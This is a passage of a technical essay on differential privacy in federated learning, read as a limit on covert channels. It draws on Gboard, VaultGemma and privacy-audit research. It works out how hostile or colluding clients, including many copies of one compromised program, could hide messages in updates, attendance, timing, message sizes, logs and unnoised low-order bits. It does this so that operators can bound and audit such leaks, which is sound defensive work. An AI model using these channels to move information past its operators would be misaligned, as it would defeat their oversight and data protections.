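| 0.3 | 8,000 bits | 80 bits | about 22 bits |

A privacy accountant, the software that calculates $\varepsilon$ for a training run, usually assumes the situation in the last column. *Federated Learning with Enhanced Privacy via Model Splitting and Random Client Participation* (2025) attributes the benefit of client sampling to uncertainty about who took part in a round. That uncertainty is realistic for a person whose data an outsider is trying to infer, but a covert sender would like to remove it.

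The cap in the last column holds even if the sender knows when it was picked, since the sender can influence only the rounds it is in. But the cap may fail if the receiver also knows which rounds those were, even if it finds out much later. A receiver who has recorded every release can discard the irrelevant ones once it has a list of rounds from the client's log.

Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz (2022) rule this out in the threat model of *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning*. They assume that the server is trustworthy, that clients follow the protocol, and that outsiders can see neither what a client sends nor whether it is communicating. They also warn that the output itself may reveal who took part when clients hold a lot of data, because the noise in their design is sized for single records.

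In their algorithm each client decides at random whether to join a round, so it can track its own privacy loss without knowing how many others are available. A hostile client could instead join every round, which at $q=1\%$ would multiply its number of rounds by 100. It could also encode a message in its attendance. If the receiver can see the traffic, joining or skipping each of 1,000 rounds conveys 1,000 bits without noise. The server therefore has to choose which clients join each round.

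Even a server that selects clients at random may not achieve the intended probability $q$. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues note that uniform sampling may be infeasible in federated learning because the number of available clients varies widely. If a server needs 1,000 clients and a million are online, $q$ is 0.1%. If only 2,000 are online at four in the morning, $q$ is 50%, and a sender can choose to be online then. DP-FTRL avoids this problem because its guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the order of the data.

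An operator bounding the channel capacity between a cooperating sender and receiver should therefore ignore the secrecy of client selection and count the rounds in which each client actually took part.

### Several senders with one message

If $k$ clients in a round work together under pure DP, the guarantee for the group is $k\varepsilon$, as it was for records. At first, the exact cap grows faster than linearly in $k$. Ten senders at $\varepsilon=0.1$ have the same cap as one sender at $\varepsilon=1$, which is 0.178 bits, about 100 times the cap for one of them alone. A hundred senders have a cap of 9.7 bits, about 54 times the cap for ten. Beyond that, growth is roughly linear.

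With Gaussian noise, the senders can all submit the same update, which then has length $kS$ in the sum, much like a batch of identical examples under record-level DP. Bun and Steinke prove that a $\rho$-zCDP mechanism has $k^2\rho$-zCDP for groups of $k$, and that Gaussian noise reaches this limit exactly. For $d$ parameters the cap is

$$\frac d2\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{k^2}{dz^2}\right)\ \text{bits},$$

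so it grows with $k^2$ until $k^2$ is comparable to $dz^2$.

The square appears only if the senders transmit the same message. If each sender transmits an independent message, Bun and Steinke's bound on the total is $k\rho$. Their Theorem 6.3 covers the cases in between. For 100 senders in ten groups of ten, with each group sharing a message, the total is at most $10\times10^2\rho$, or 721 bits at $z=1$.

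| Senders in the round | Total if each has its own message | Total if all send the same message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 10 | 7.2 bits | 72 bits |
| 100 | 72 bits | 7,200 bits |
| 1,000 | 721 bits | 500,000 bits |

(One million parameters, $z=1$.)

The guarantee for each client still holds in the last column. Cuff and Yu's noisy mean of identical entries, which showed how a sender can exploit record-level DP, explains how this is possible when the entries are clients. If all clients submit the same bit $X$, then

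$$I(X_i;Y\mid X^{-i})=0\qquad\text{but}\qquad I(X_i;Y)\approx 1\ \text{bit}.$$

Someone who knows what all the other clients sent already knows the bit, but a receiver with no prior knowledge learns almost all of it. A per-client cap therefore does not protect against a message that many clients repeat. With Gaussian noise at $z=1$, the receiver can decode a yes or no correctly 99.9% of the time if three clients repeat it.

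A sender cannot raise the cap by recruiting other clients through the shared model. Suppose only one hospital's software has a secret, and its accomplices at 999 other hospitals see only the released models. They can try to decode the secret from those models and repeat it in later rounds, but the receiver has the same releases, so this gives it no new information. In the chain rule, conditioning on the earlier releases fixes the accomplices' updates, so only one client's update still depends on the secret. The cap therefore stays at 0.72 bits for each round in which that client takes part.

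The accomplices can help only if they learn the message some other way. They might have a network connection that the operator does not monitor, their software might have contained the message from the start, or they might all observe the same thing.

### When every client runs the same system

The last possibility is serious if all the clients run copies of one compromised program. Copies that share a key and receive the same input can compute the same coded update without ever communicating. With 1,000 such clients in a round, a million parameters and $z=1$, the ratio $k^2/(dz^2)$ is exactly 1, and the cap is

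$$500{,}000\times\log_2 2=500{,}000\ \text{bits per round}.$$

That is enough for about 10,000 words of plain text. Ten rounds would allow 5 million bits. To get back to 0.72 bits per round, the aggregator would need a noise multiplier of 1,000.

No mechanism could remove this leak and still be useful. Bun and Steinke consider a database in which all $n$ entries are copies of one random string of $d$ bits. A mechanism that estimates the average entry accurately must reveal most of that string, since the string is the average. They use this to prove that an accurate $\rho$-zCDP mechanism needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{d/\rho}$ entries. Federated training is meant to learn what the clients have in common, which would include a message that they all repeat.

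### How many clients can cooperate?

A cap on hidden bits thus depends on $k$, the largest number of clients that could be transmitting the same message in one round. Differential privacy does not supply $k$, so the operator has to assume a value and justify it by how the system is built and run.

Before admitting a client, the operator should verify that it corresponds to a real device or institution, because otherwise one attacker could register a thousand clients. This prevents fake clients but doesn't help against genuine ones that run the same compromised software.

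For those, the operator can count how many clients depend on any one supplier. If ten suppliers each provide the software for 100 of the 1,000 clients in a round, a single compromised supplier means $k=100$ and a cap of 7,200 bits. The operator also has to account for components that suppliers share. If all ten build on the same underlying model or library, a flaw there could affect all 1,000 clients.

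Random selection from a large and varied population also keeps $k$ down. If 1% of a million clients are compromised and the server picks 1,000 at random, about 10 will be compromised on average. The expected value of $k^2$ is then about 110, slightly more than $10^2$ because $k$ varies from round to round, and the expected cap at $z=1$ is 79 bits. But the 1% is an assumption about how far a compromise could spread.

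By the argument about accomplices, isolating the clients from each other keeps what they can leak about a secret only one of them has seen under the single-sender cap, as long as they can communicate only through the released models. Isolation does not limit messages about information they can all see.

The aggregator can also enforce a limit directly by making the supplier the unit of protection. It sums the updates from all of a supplier's clients and clips that sum to length $S$ before combining it with the others and adding noise. Together, the supplier's clients can then convey at most 0.72 bits per release at $z=1$, however many there are. If every client in a fleet runs the same system, there is only one such group, and the operator has to either set $k$ to the number of clients in the round or clip the entire sum as though it came from a single sender.

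## What does the bound cost in useful learning?

If an operator clips a fleet's whole sum as though it came from one sender, a release at $z=1$ conveys at most 0.72 bits. That limit applies both to hidden messages and to everything the model was supposed to learn from the fleet in that round. Differential privacy limits how strongly the output can depend on the input, and its definition doesn't distinguish covert messages from useful information.

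### A single exporter has one budget

Suppose one system exports updates. Let $L$ be the useful lesson in an update, $H$ a hidden message, and $C$ the channel's capacity. The chain rule gives

$$I(L;Y)+I(H;Y\mid L)=I(L,H;Y)\le C.$$

An operator who wants 8,000 useful bits per release needs a capacity of at least 8,000 bits, and a hostile sender can use all of that capacity for $H$. At $z=1$, 1,000 releases carry at most 721 bits, about enough to specify 22 parameters at 32 bits each. Changing the noise would not help, because the inequality holds for any mechanism.

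Cuff and Yu discuss a stricter definition, free-lunch privacy, that leads to the same problem. It requires the $\varepsilon$ inequality for every pair of databases, not only for neighbours. The output then contains at most $\varepsilon$ nats about the entire database, whatever the data are and whatever the reader already knows. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the output is therefore nearly useless. If a database has only one entry, any two databases are neighbours under replacement, so ordinary DP for a single exporter is free-lunch privacy.

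Ordinary DP is less restrictive when the database has more entries. Cuff and Yu show that the output of an $\varepsilon$-DP mechanism can contain at most $\min\{n\varepsilon,(n\varepsilon)^2\}$ nats of information about a database of $n$ entries. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is 0.01 nats for one entry and 1,000 nats for 10,000 entries. They call this a crude bound on usefulness that does harm unless $n$ is large.

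### How many clients before a shared lesson stands out?

In a federated round, the server divides the noisy sum by the number of clients $n$, so each parameter of the average has noise of standard deviation $zS/n$. Suppose that every honest client's update contains the same component, of length $cS$, spread evenly over $d$ parameters. Averaging leaves this component unchanged, at $cS/\sqrt d$ per parameter. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

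$$r=\frac{cS/\sqrt d}{zS/n}=\frac{cn}{z\sqrt d}.$$

The table below takes a million parameters, $z=1$ and the most favourable case, $c=1$, in which the clients agree completely.

| Clients | Noise per parameter | Shared signal per parameter | Ratio | Most the release can convey about the shared component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $S$ | $0.001\,S$ | 0.001 | 0.72 bits |
| 100 | $0.01\,S$ | $0.001\,S$ | 0.1 | 7,200 bits |
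| 10,000 | $0.0001\,S$ | $0.001\,S$ | 10 | 3.3 million bits |

The last column uses the formula for accomplices who all send the same message, because honest clients who have learned the same thing reinforce each other in the same way. In every row, a client acting alone can still convey at most 0.72 bits.

The signal equals the noise at $n=z\sqrt d/c$, which is 1,000 clients here. If only a tenth of each update's length is common to all clients, the signal equals the noise at 10,000 clients and is three times the noise at 30,000.

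Learning something simpler takes far fewer clients. If the receiver knows the direction of the signal in advance, only the noise along that direction matters, and signal and noise are equal at $n=z/c$, or ten clients for $c=0.1$. A hundred machines could therefore report an average fault rate quite accurately under a cap that would prevent them from training a million parameters.

More rounds also help, but they raise each client's total cap. Repeating the same lesson over $T$ rounds with fresh noise raises the ratio to $r=cn\sqrt T/(z\sqrt d)$, while the cap for a client that takes part every time rises to $0.72\,T/z^2$ bits. Eliminating $T/z^2$ from these two expressions gives

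$$\text{cap per client}=0.72\,\frac{r^2d}{c^2n^2}\ \text{bits}.$$

Neither $z$ nor $T$ appears in the formula, so the operator gains nothing by adding more noise and training for longer. With a million parameters, $c=1$ and $r=1$, each client can convey up to 72 bits if there are 100 clients, and up to 0.0072 bits if there are 10,000. If a larger population of $N$ clients takes turns, with $n$ in each round, $n^2$ becomes $nN$.

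A cleverer algorithm cannot escape this dependence on $d$ and $n$ in general. Xiang and colleagues prove that under client-level DP with $\varepsilon$ below 1, there are training problems on which every algorithm has an expected squared error of at least the order of

$$\frac{d\,\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2n^2}.$$

The amount of data per client does not appear in this bound. Xiang and colleagues explain that in the worst case a client may hold many copies of one data point, so extra examples add nothing. In practice, more data probably makes honest updates agree more closely, which raises $c$, but the operator of 50 robots cannot count on longer recordings to make up for having too few robots.

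### Gboard: the same learning with a lower cap

Google trains the language models in Gboard, its phone keyboard, with client-level DP. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared training runs with 500 phones per round at $z=0.54$ and 6,500 phones per round at $z=7$. The noise on the average is about $0.00108\,S$ in both. On more than three language tasks, the final quality was similar, or slightly better with more phones. But the cap on one phone is lower in the 6,500-phone runs by a factor of $(7/0.54)^2\approx168$, which for one release with fresh noise is a drop from 2.5 bits to 0.015.

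The production models also did well in live tests, where Xu and colleagues compared them with earlier neural networks trained without DP for US English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English. Changes in the rate at which users picked a suggested word ranged from −0.39% to +0.19%. The private models had first trained on public web text, which saved about 1,000 rounds of private training in one test, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise.

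These are small models, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters. According to *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025), production systems that combine federated learning with DP on phones reliably train only models of about 10 million parameters. Noise is one reason, but language models on phones are usually this small anyway because they have to respond quickly with limited memory and computing power (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, 2024). For larger models, Google has also turned to privacy-preserving synthetic data. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes how this data can improve both small and large models for Gboard.

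### Gboard's guarantees in bits

Google publishes a $\rho$ for a whole training run. The cap is $\rho$ nats, and multiplying by 1.443 converts it to bits. In these guarantees, two inputs are neighbours if one is the other with all of a device's updates replaced by zeros. This works like removing the device, so the cap doesn't need to be doubled. Every model in the table below used $z=7$ and at least 6,500 devices per round.

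| Next-word model (2023) | Estimated devices | Rounds | Most times one device takes part | ρ | Cap per device, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US English, with secure aggregation | 15 million | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.36 bits |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.2 million | 1,900 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.50 bits |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.65 bits |
| Indian English | 7.7 million | 1,290 | 6 | 1.14 | 1.64 bits |
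| US English | 13 million | 2,800 | 7 | 1.31 | 1.89 bits |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.8 million | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | 2.68 bits |

The first row is easy to reproduce. These models use DP-FTRL, which keeps a tree of noisy sums. In the worst case, the phone's two updates each shift ten separate nodes by $S$, and together they shift the node covering the first 1,024 rounds by $2S$. The squared shifts add up to $24S^2$. Dividing by $2z^2S^2$ gives $\rho\approx0.245$, close to the published figure.

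The last row shows the effect of a small population. Each round needs 6,500 phones and only 830,000 are available, so the same phones have to return sooner. The Portuguese model has the weakest guarantee even though it trained for the fewest rounds.

Google's first production guarantee, for a Spanish model in February 2022, had $\rho=0.81$ (1.17 bits), according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023). Later figures are mostly lower. *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (2024) gives $\rho=0.42$ (0.61 bits) for Indian English and $\rho=0.5$ (0.72 bits) for US English, each after 1,200 rounds. The Indian English figure improved because phones waited longer between contributions. McMahan, Xu and Zhang report that replacing the tree with a more efficient pattern of correlated noise reduced $\rho$ for one production model from 0.52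 to 0.24, with all other settings unchanged.

Each figure covers one training run, so a phone that helps train several models has a higher total. The German next-word model has $\rho=0.48$, and a second German model, which ranks candidate words while the user types, has $\rho=0.89$. A phone that contributed the maximum to both could convey up to 1.98 bits.

All of these caps assume that the phone follows the algorithm. Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee covers clients that do so faithfully, including the limits on participation. The phone clips its own update, and a timer on the phone controls when it may take part again. In the run with the lowest $\rho$, secure aggregation also prevented the server from clipping the updates again.

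A hostile phone could ignore its timer and join all 1,360 rounds of that run. Even if a cryptographic proof enforced the length limit, the phone could then shift every node in the tree, and its cap would rise from 0.36 bits to about 33,000. If nobody enforced the length limit either, the noise would provide no useful cap. The published values therefore show how little a phone could convey, at an acceptable loss of quality, if the operator enforced both the length limit and the timer limit outside the phone.

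### A language model with record-level privacy

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a billion-parameter language model that Google trained with DP from the start. The guarantee is $\varepsilon\le2.0$ at $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Gboard's lowest $\rho$ corresponds to a higher $\varepsilon$, 4.49 at $\delta=10^{-10}$, but its unit of protection is different, so the comparison does not by itself show that VaultGemma's guarantee is stricter.

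This $\varepsilon$ does not give a cap on the bits a client can convey. A long document fills several sequences, the training data can include the same document up to seven times, and Sinha and colleagues point out that repeated sequences count as separate units. By the group-privacy formula, the $\delta$ for 13 sequences exceeds 1, so the published $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair guarantees nothing about a contributor who supplied about 13,000 tokens. Even for one sequence, a pair with a positive $\delta$ does not cap the bits unless more is known about the mechanism. The guarantee also does not limit the party that runs the training and publishes the weights.

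The accuracy results are still useful for judging what noise costs in a large model:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without DP | GPT-2 1.5B, without DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma builds on an older design than Gemma 3, so DP may not account for the whole gap between them.

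VaultGemma reached these scores with about 518,000 sequences per training step and a noise multiplier of 0.61. A federated run with the same noise per parameter, relative to the clipping norm, would need 518,000 clients in every round, about 80 times as many phones as Gboard uses. Each client could convey up to 1.9 bits per round.

### Experiments with fewer clients

An early experiment by Geyer and colleagues (2017) shows the effect of changing the number of clients and little else. They trained a handwritten-digit classifier at a client-level $\varepsilon$ of 8 and stopped when $\delta$ reached a preset limit.

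| Clients | Limit on δ | Rounds completed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, without DP | none | 380 | 97% |
| 100 | $10^{-3}$ | 11 | 78% |
| 1,000 | $10^{-5}$ | 54 | 92% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-6}$ | 412 | 96% |

Every client had 600 images, and the larger groups of clients reused images to reach that number. The gain from 78% to 96%, despite stricter limits on $\delta$, therefore came mainly from hiding each client's contribution among more clients. Digit recognition is an easy task, and better algorithms have since appeared, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest.

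In 2022, Hu and colleagues still described the accuracy losses in earlier client-level work as significant, and attributed them to the large amount of noise that models with many parameters need. Their scheme sends fewer coordinates, which reduces the number of noisy parameters but also discards some of what the clients learned.

In recent experiments, Xiang and colleagues trained image classifiers for 800 rounds with 1,000 clients, 250 of them malicious. They tested four robust ways of combining updates within their own framework, and only two achieved meaningful accuracy under client-level DP. These were also the only two for which one client's influence shrinks as the number of clients grows. With the other two, the server cannot reduce the noise by recruiting more clients, so adding clients does not make useful accuracy possible under the cap.

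### Which deployments can afford the cap?

Gboard's noise level gives a rough standard for other fleets. Suppose that a million-parameter model can also tolerate noise of $0.00108\,S$ on the average, and that every client takes part in all of 1,000 rounds with fresh noise. The operator can then choose $z$ in proportion to the number of clients:

| Clients in the fleet | Noise multiplier | Cap per client and round | Cap per client, whole run |
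|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.8 | 0.006 bits | 6.2 bits |
| 1,000 | 1.08 | 0.62 bits | 620 bits |
| 100 | 0.108 | 62 bits | 62,000 bits |
| 1 | 0.00108 | 450,000 bits | 450 million bits |

With tens of thousands of independent clients or more, the cap causes an acceptable loss of useful learning. Each client can convey only a few bits over the whole training run, and fewer if clients from a larger population take turns. Fleets of phones, cars and household devices can be this large, but their clients count as independent only if no single compromised supplier controls many of them.

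At 1,000 clients, whether the bound is low enough depends on the size of the secret. 620 bits is a tiny fraction of what a single unprotected update could carry, but it is enough for four 128-bit encryption keys. If that is too much, the operator could train for fewer rounds, accept a noisier model, or have the fleet train fewer parameters.

A fleet of 100 hospitals or factories cannot train a million parameters under a strict cap at this noise level, but it could train a much smaller model. For 1,000 parameters with $c=0.1$ and $r=1$, the formula gives a cap per client of 7.2 bits over the whole run. The cap would be even lower for summary statistics.

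For a single exporting system, no noise setting gives both a useful million-parameter update and a small cap. The noise in the last row reduces the capacity of a raw 32-bit update by almost 99%, but still leaves 450,000 bits per release. The same row applies to a fleet of any size if all its clients run one system that the operator does not trust, because the operator then treats them as a single sender. Such an operator can still allow an occasional yes-or-no answer if some wrong answers are acceptable.

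## Can the bound be tested on a running system, and what does it leave out?

The limits on hidden bits come from proofs about a mechanism, but the operator runs a program, and a bug can make the program leak more than the mechanism would. Inspecting the program's output won't show whether this has happened, because a sum with too little noise still looks like a noisy sum. As Sarwate and colleagues point out, differential privacy measures risk as a property of the algorithm, not of the data it releases.

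The operator can instead act as the sender by running a privacy audit. The auditor inserts known signals, called canaries, has a decoder guess them from the output, and computes the smallest $\varepsilon$ consistent with the decoder's accuracy. This is a lower limit on $\varepsilon$, whereas a proof gives an upper limit. If the lower limit is above the claimed $\varepsilon$, the proof or the program is wrong.

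### Thousands of coin flips in one run

Early audits trained a model hundreds or thousands of times, with and without one canary. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) showed how to audit with a single run. The auditor prepares many canaries, flips a fair coin for each and includes only those whose coin lands heads. After training, the auditor scores each canary by how strongly the output suggests it was included. The decoder guesses "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and it may abstain on the rest.

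Under $\varepsilon$-DP, a guess about one coin is right with probability at most $p = e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, the cap for a one-bit message. Steinke and colleagues use the independence of the coins to extend this result to thousands of canaries in the same run, without the group privacy bound that would multiply $\varepsilon$ by the number of canaries. Their proof takes the coins one at a time and shows that, given the output and the earlier coins, the odds on the next coin cannot exceed $e^{\varepsilon}$. The number of correct guesses out of $r$ is therefore no more likely to be high than the number of heads in $r$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. A positive $\delta$ adds at most $2m\delta$ to the probability of a high count, where $m$ is the number of canaries.

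Suppose the decoder gets 750 of 1,000 guesses right and $\delta=0$. The best estimate of $\varepsilon$ is $\ln 3\approx1.10$, and with 95% confidence $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.98. If it gets 75 of 100 right, the lower bound is only 0.70. Only the first result would refute a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 0.9.

Steinke and colleagues audited DP-SGD on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 5,000 canaries. They used the most favourable setting for an auditor, who could see every training step and insert gradients that were zero in all coordinates but one. For claimed $\varepsilon$ values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, they obtained lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 8, the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%.

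A gap between 3.5 and 8 may come from the audit rather than from a loose proof. Steinke and colleagues also simulated an ideal audit of Gaussian noise at $z=1$, where the true $\varepsilon$ is 4.38 at $\delta=10^{-5}$. With 100,000 canaries, the decoder did best by guessing only 1,510 coins. It got 1,439 right, which gives a lower bound of 2.675 on $\varepsilon$. This bound is so far below the true value because the method's theorem covers every $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP algorithm, including contrived ones whose rare failures affect many canaries at once. Allowing for those algorithms multiplies the effect of $\delta$ by 100 or 1,000 in the settings the paper considers.

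### The audit as a noisy channel

Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, describe an audit in covert-channel terms. The auditor draws $n$ random bits, and a generator turns each bit into one data item. The bit decides whether the item is included under add-or-remove, or which of two different items is used under replacement. Each item may enter only one run. The algorithm under test is the noisy channel, and a decoder tries to recover the bits using only what the algorithm releases.

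Instead of a single pair $(\varepsilon,\delta)$, they use the whole error curve $f$, where $f(x)$ is the lowest miss rate the guarantee allows at a false-alarm rate of $x$. If both values of a bit are equally likely, their Theorem 2 limits the mutual information between the bit and the decoder's guess to

$$u=\max_x\left[h\!\left(\frac{1+f(x)-x}{2}\right)-\frac{h(f(x))+h(x)}{2}\right]\ \text{bits}.$$

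Theorem 3 converts this into a minimum error rate $p$ for each bit, through $1-h(p)\le u$. For Gaussian noise at $z=1$ and a canary either present or absent, $u$ is 0.109 bits and the decoder must get at least 30.9% of the bits wrong. The auditor counts the errors, finds the highest error rate consistent with the count at 95% confidence, and looks up the error curve with that minimum. The auditor then converts the curve to an $\varepsilon$ at the chosen $\delta$.

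A covert sender can use two opposite updates instead, which lowers the minimum error rate to 15.9% and raises the information per guess to 0.37 bits. An operator worried about covert channels should therefore choose the canary's sign by coin flip.

In tests on plain Gaussian noise, Xiang, Wang and Wang assigned one canary to each coordinate and guessed "present" if the noisy value was above 0.5. Their estimate from one run almost exactly matched the true privacy level, while the 2023 method's estimate stayed below it. For Laplace noise, both methods reached the true value, but the new one needed about a tenth as many canaries. The results for randomized response were similar, except that the older method still fell short at $\varepsilon=4$. On DP-SGD with CIFAR-10, neither method reached the claimed $\varepsilon$ even with 10,000 canaries, though the new method had a clear advantage with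 1,000.

Their Theorem 5 explains when a single run can be enough. Let $B_i$ be one bit, $\hat B_i$ the guess and $B_{-i}$ all the other bits. Then

$$1-h(p_i)\le I(B_i;\hat B_i)\le I(B_i;\hat B_i\mid B_{-i})\le u.$$

If the other canaries influence the guess, the second inequality is strict, so even a perfect decoder cannot reach the minimum error rate. To avoid this interference, $n$ canaries need at least $n$ independent draws of noise, and $n$ must be large enough for reliable statistics. A million-parameter update easily meets both conditions. A fleet's average fault rate, published as one number, has only one draw of noise, so the operator would have to repeat the release many times.

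### A bug that an audit caught

Xiang, Wang and Wang also audited a published refinement of DP-SGD that contained an error. It divides each example's gradient by the batch size before clipping it, whereas DP-SGD should clip first. One example can then shift the average by the full clipping length, so the noise is too small by a factor equal to the batch size. Their audit detected the violation at every privacy level they tested, while the 2023 method detected it only when the claimed $\varepsilon$ was small.

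If the same mistake were made at client level, with 1,000 clients, a million parameters and a nominal $z$ of 1, a single hostile client could send up to 500,000 hidden bits per release instead of 0.72.

Better decoders make such faults easier to find. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) project the noisy gradient at each step onto the canary's direction, add up the results over the run and divide by the square root of the number of steps. By the central limit theorem, these scores approximately follow one normal distribution for canaries left out and another for those included. The auditor estimates both distributions and calculates $\varepsilon$ from them, without reducing each score to a yes or no. For DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 8, this gave a lower bound of about 6.7, compared with 4.7 from an earlier audit based on error curves and 3.3 from the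 method of Steinke and colleagues. The higher figure depends on the additional assumption that the other examples' gradients hardly overlap with the canary's direction, which Agrawal and colleagues found to hold in their experiments.

### Whole clients as canaries

Most audits insert single training examples, which correspond to record-level DP. A covert sender who writes a whole update is closer to the test clients in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023). Each test client has its own random vector of length $S$ and submits it whenever the server selects that client. Random vectors in millions of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the honest updates, so they hardly interfere with either.

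The decoder measures the cosine of the angle between each vector and the released model. For a vector that nobody submitted, the cosine follows a known distribution, approximately normal with variance $1/d$, so the auditor doesn't need a second run without the test clients. In simulations of a single Gaussian release with ten million parameters, the average estimate matched true values of 1, 3 and 10.

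Andrew and colleagues then trained a word-prediction model with 4.1 million parameters on text from 341,000 Stack Overflow users. Training took 2,048 rounds, and each client took part in one round. Adding 1,000 test clients reduced the model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

| Noise multiplier | ε from the proof | Estimate from all rounds | Estimate from the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
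| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.69 | 0.57 |

The estimate of 382 exceeds the proven limit of 300. This would indicate a bug if 382 were a true lower bound, but Andrew and colleagues stress that it is only an estimate. They also calculated a lower bound with 95% confidence, but with 1,000 test clients this bound could not exceed 6.24 even if the decoder made no mistakes.

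The low estimates are not reassuring either. At a noise multiplier of 0.2317, the decoder was not given the round in which a client had taken part, so it used the largest cosine from all 2,048 rounds. A receiver who knew the round and the honest updates could tell whether the client had taken part about 98% of the time. The estimates for the final model are low partly because it contains the noise of every round but only one contribution from each test client. They rose sharply when test clients took part up to eight times, and a covert sender may take part far more often.

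*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) applies a similar test to Private Evolution, a method for producing synthetic data. It compares runs in which a known user is absent with runs in which the user is eligible and takes part with some probability. Its decoder accounts for both the DP noise and the random participation of other users. The audit sets its decision threshold using one part of the results and calculates the lower bound from another. Steinke and colleagues instead chose the best number of guesses using the same data they reported, which they acknowledge lowers confidence in their bounds.

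For a covert channel, the operator should also test the clipping. The test clients of Andrew and colleagues always submit vectors of exactly the permitted length, so they would not reveal an aggregator that fails to shorten longer ones. Suppose the operator prepares 20 test clients whose updates are ten times the permitted length, each confined to its own coordinate, and flips a coin for each client to decide whether it takes part. At $z=1$, correct clipping limits the decoder to 69.1% accuracy in guessing whether each client took part, so it would get all 20 right only about once in 1,600 audits. Without clipping, it would almost always get all 20 right.

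### Why a passed audit proves little

A failed audit is strong evidence against a claimed bound, but a passed audit shows only that one set of signals and one decoder stayed within the limit. The sender and receiver may have a better code, and the decoder in an audit is often weak. According to *UniAud* (2025), one-run audits with access only to the final model give much looser results than those with access to every training step, and may understate the risk. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) scores each canary by the final model's error on it, whereas a receiver with a shared key could examine all the parameters.

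A one-run audit misses some leaks even with the best possible decoder. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) gives examples of such algorithms that have no finite $\varepsilon$. One publishes a single randomly chosen record, so a decoder that must guess many coins has no information about most of them. Another publishes only whether the number of 1s in its input is odd or even. Someone who knows all the bits but one can work out the last one exactly, but the audit's decoder doesn't know the others and can do no better than chance.

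The most important example for a covert channel is a mechanism that releases its entire input with probability $p$ and otherwise releases nothing, like the erasure channel. The best decoder's expected accuracy is $\frac12+\frac p2$, or 50.0005% at $p=10^{-5}$. At that $p$, an auditor would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one release. Keinan and colleagues note that no audit with a limited number of runs can avoid this problem. An operator can therefore rule out such releases only by examining the mechanism and its code.

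### Outputs that the proof does not cover

The proof covers the noisy sum, but a running system also produces network traffic, error messages and performance figures. Let $W$ be the hidden message, $Y$ the noisy sum with capacity $C$, and $V$ everything else the receiver can observe. If $V$ can take $N$ different values, then

$$I(W;Y,V)=I(W;Y)+I(W;V\mid Y)\le C+\log_2N\ \text{bits}.$$

With $C=0.72$ bits, the second term can easily be larger. In the table below, the number of possible times and sizes is only an example.

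| What the receiver can observe | Most it adds per round | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one client's connection drops | 1 bit | Count a missing update as zeros and hide attendance from outsiders |
| A release time the sender can delay by up to 1,023 seconds, to the nearest second | 10 bits | Publish on a fixed schedule |
| A compressed update with 1,024 possible sizes | 10 bits | Pad every message to the same size |
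| One client's training error, as a 32-bit number | 32 bits | Clip it, add noise and count it towards the client's cap |

A receiver without network access can still measure the delay if the aggregator waits for its slowest client and the receiver can see when the new model appears. Logs and crash reports are harder to bound because they may contain text of any length. The operator can restrict them to a short list of fixed codes and keep them away from anyone who might be the receiver.

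*Differential Privacy Under Fire* (Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, 2011) treats such leaks as attacks on database systems. In those systems, an untrusted analyst submits a program that runs on private records, and the system adds noise to the answer. The program can still reveal something about a record through its running time, memory it shares between records, or the amount of privacy budget it uses.

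To prevent leaks through timing, they give the program a fixed amount of time for each piece of data. If it finishes early, the system waits, and if it overruns, the system stops it and substitutes a default value. The default counts as an ordinary input to the noisy calculation, so the proof covers it. Their programming language does not permit shared memory, and the system works out the privacy loss before it runs the program. Queries take longer under this design. A federated server can apply the same idea by closing every round at a fixed time and replacing late updates with zeros.

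### Gaps between the proof and the code

Even the noisy sum a system computes may differ from the one in the proof. Xiang, Wang and Wang mention random seeds and floating-point arithmetic as sources of error in real implementations.

Proofs for Gaussian noise assume real numbers with unlimited precision, but a computer can represent only certain values. If adding noise cannot turn one of those values into another, some outputs are possible under one message and impossible under another. For example, if the updates are multiples of $2^{-16}$ but the noise is always a multiple of $2^{-10}$, the last six binary digits of every coordinate receive no noise. A million-parameter update could convey 6 million bits this way without exceeding a clipping norm of 1.

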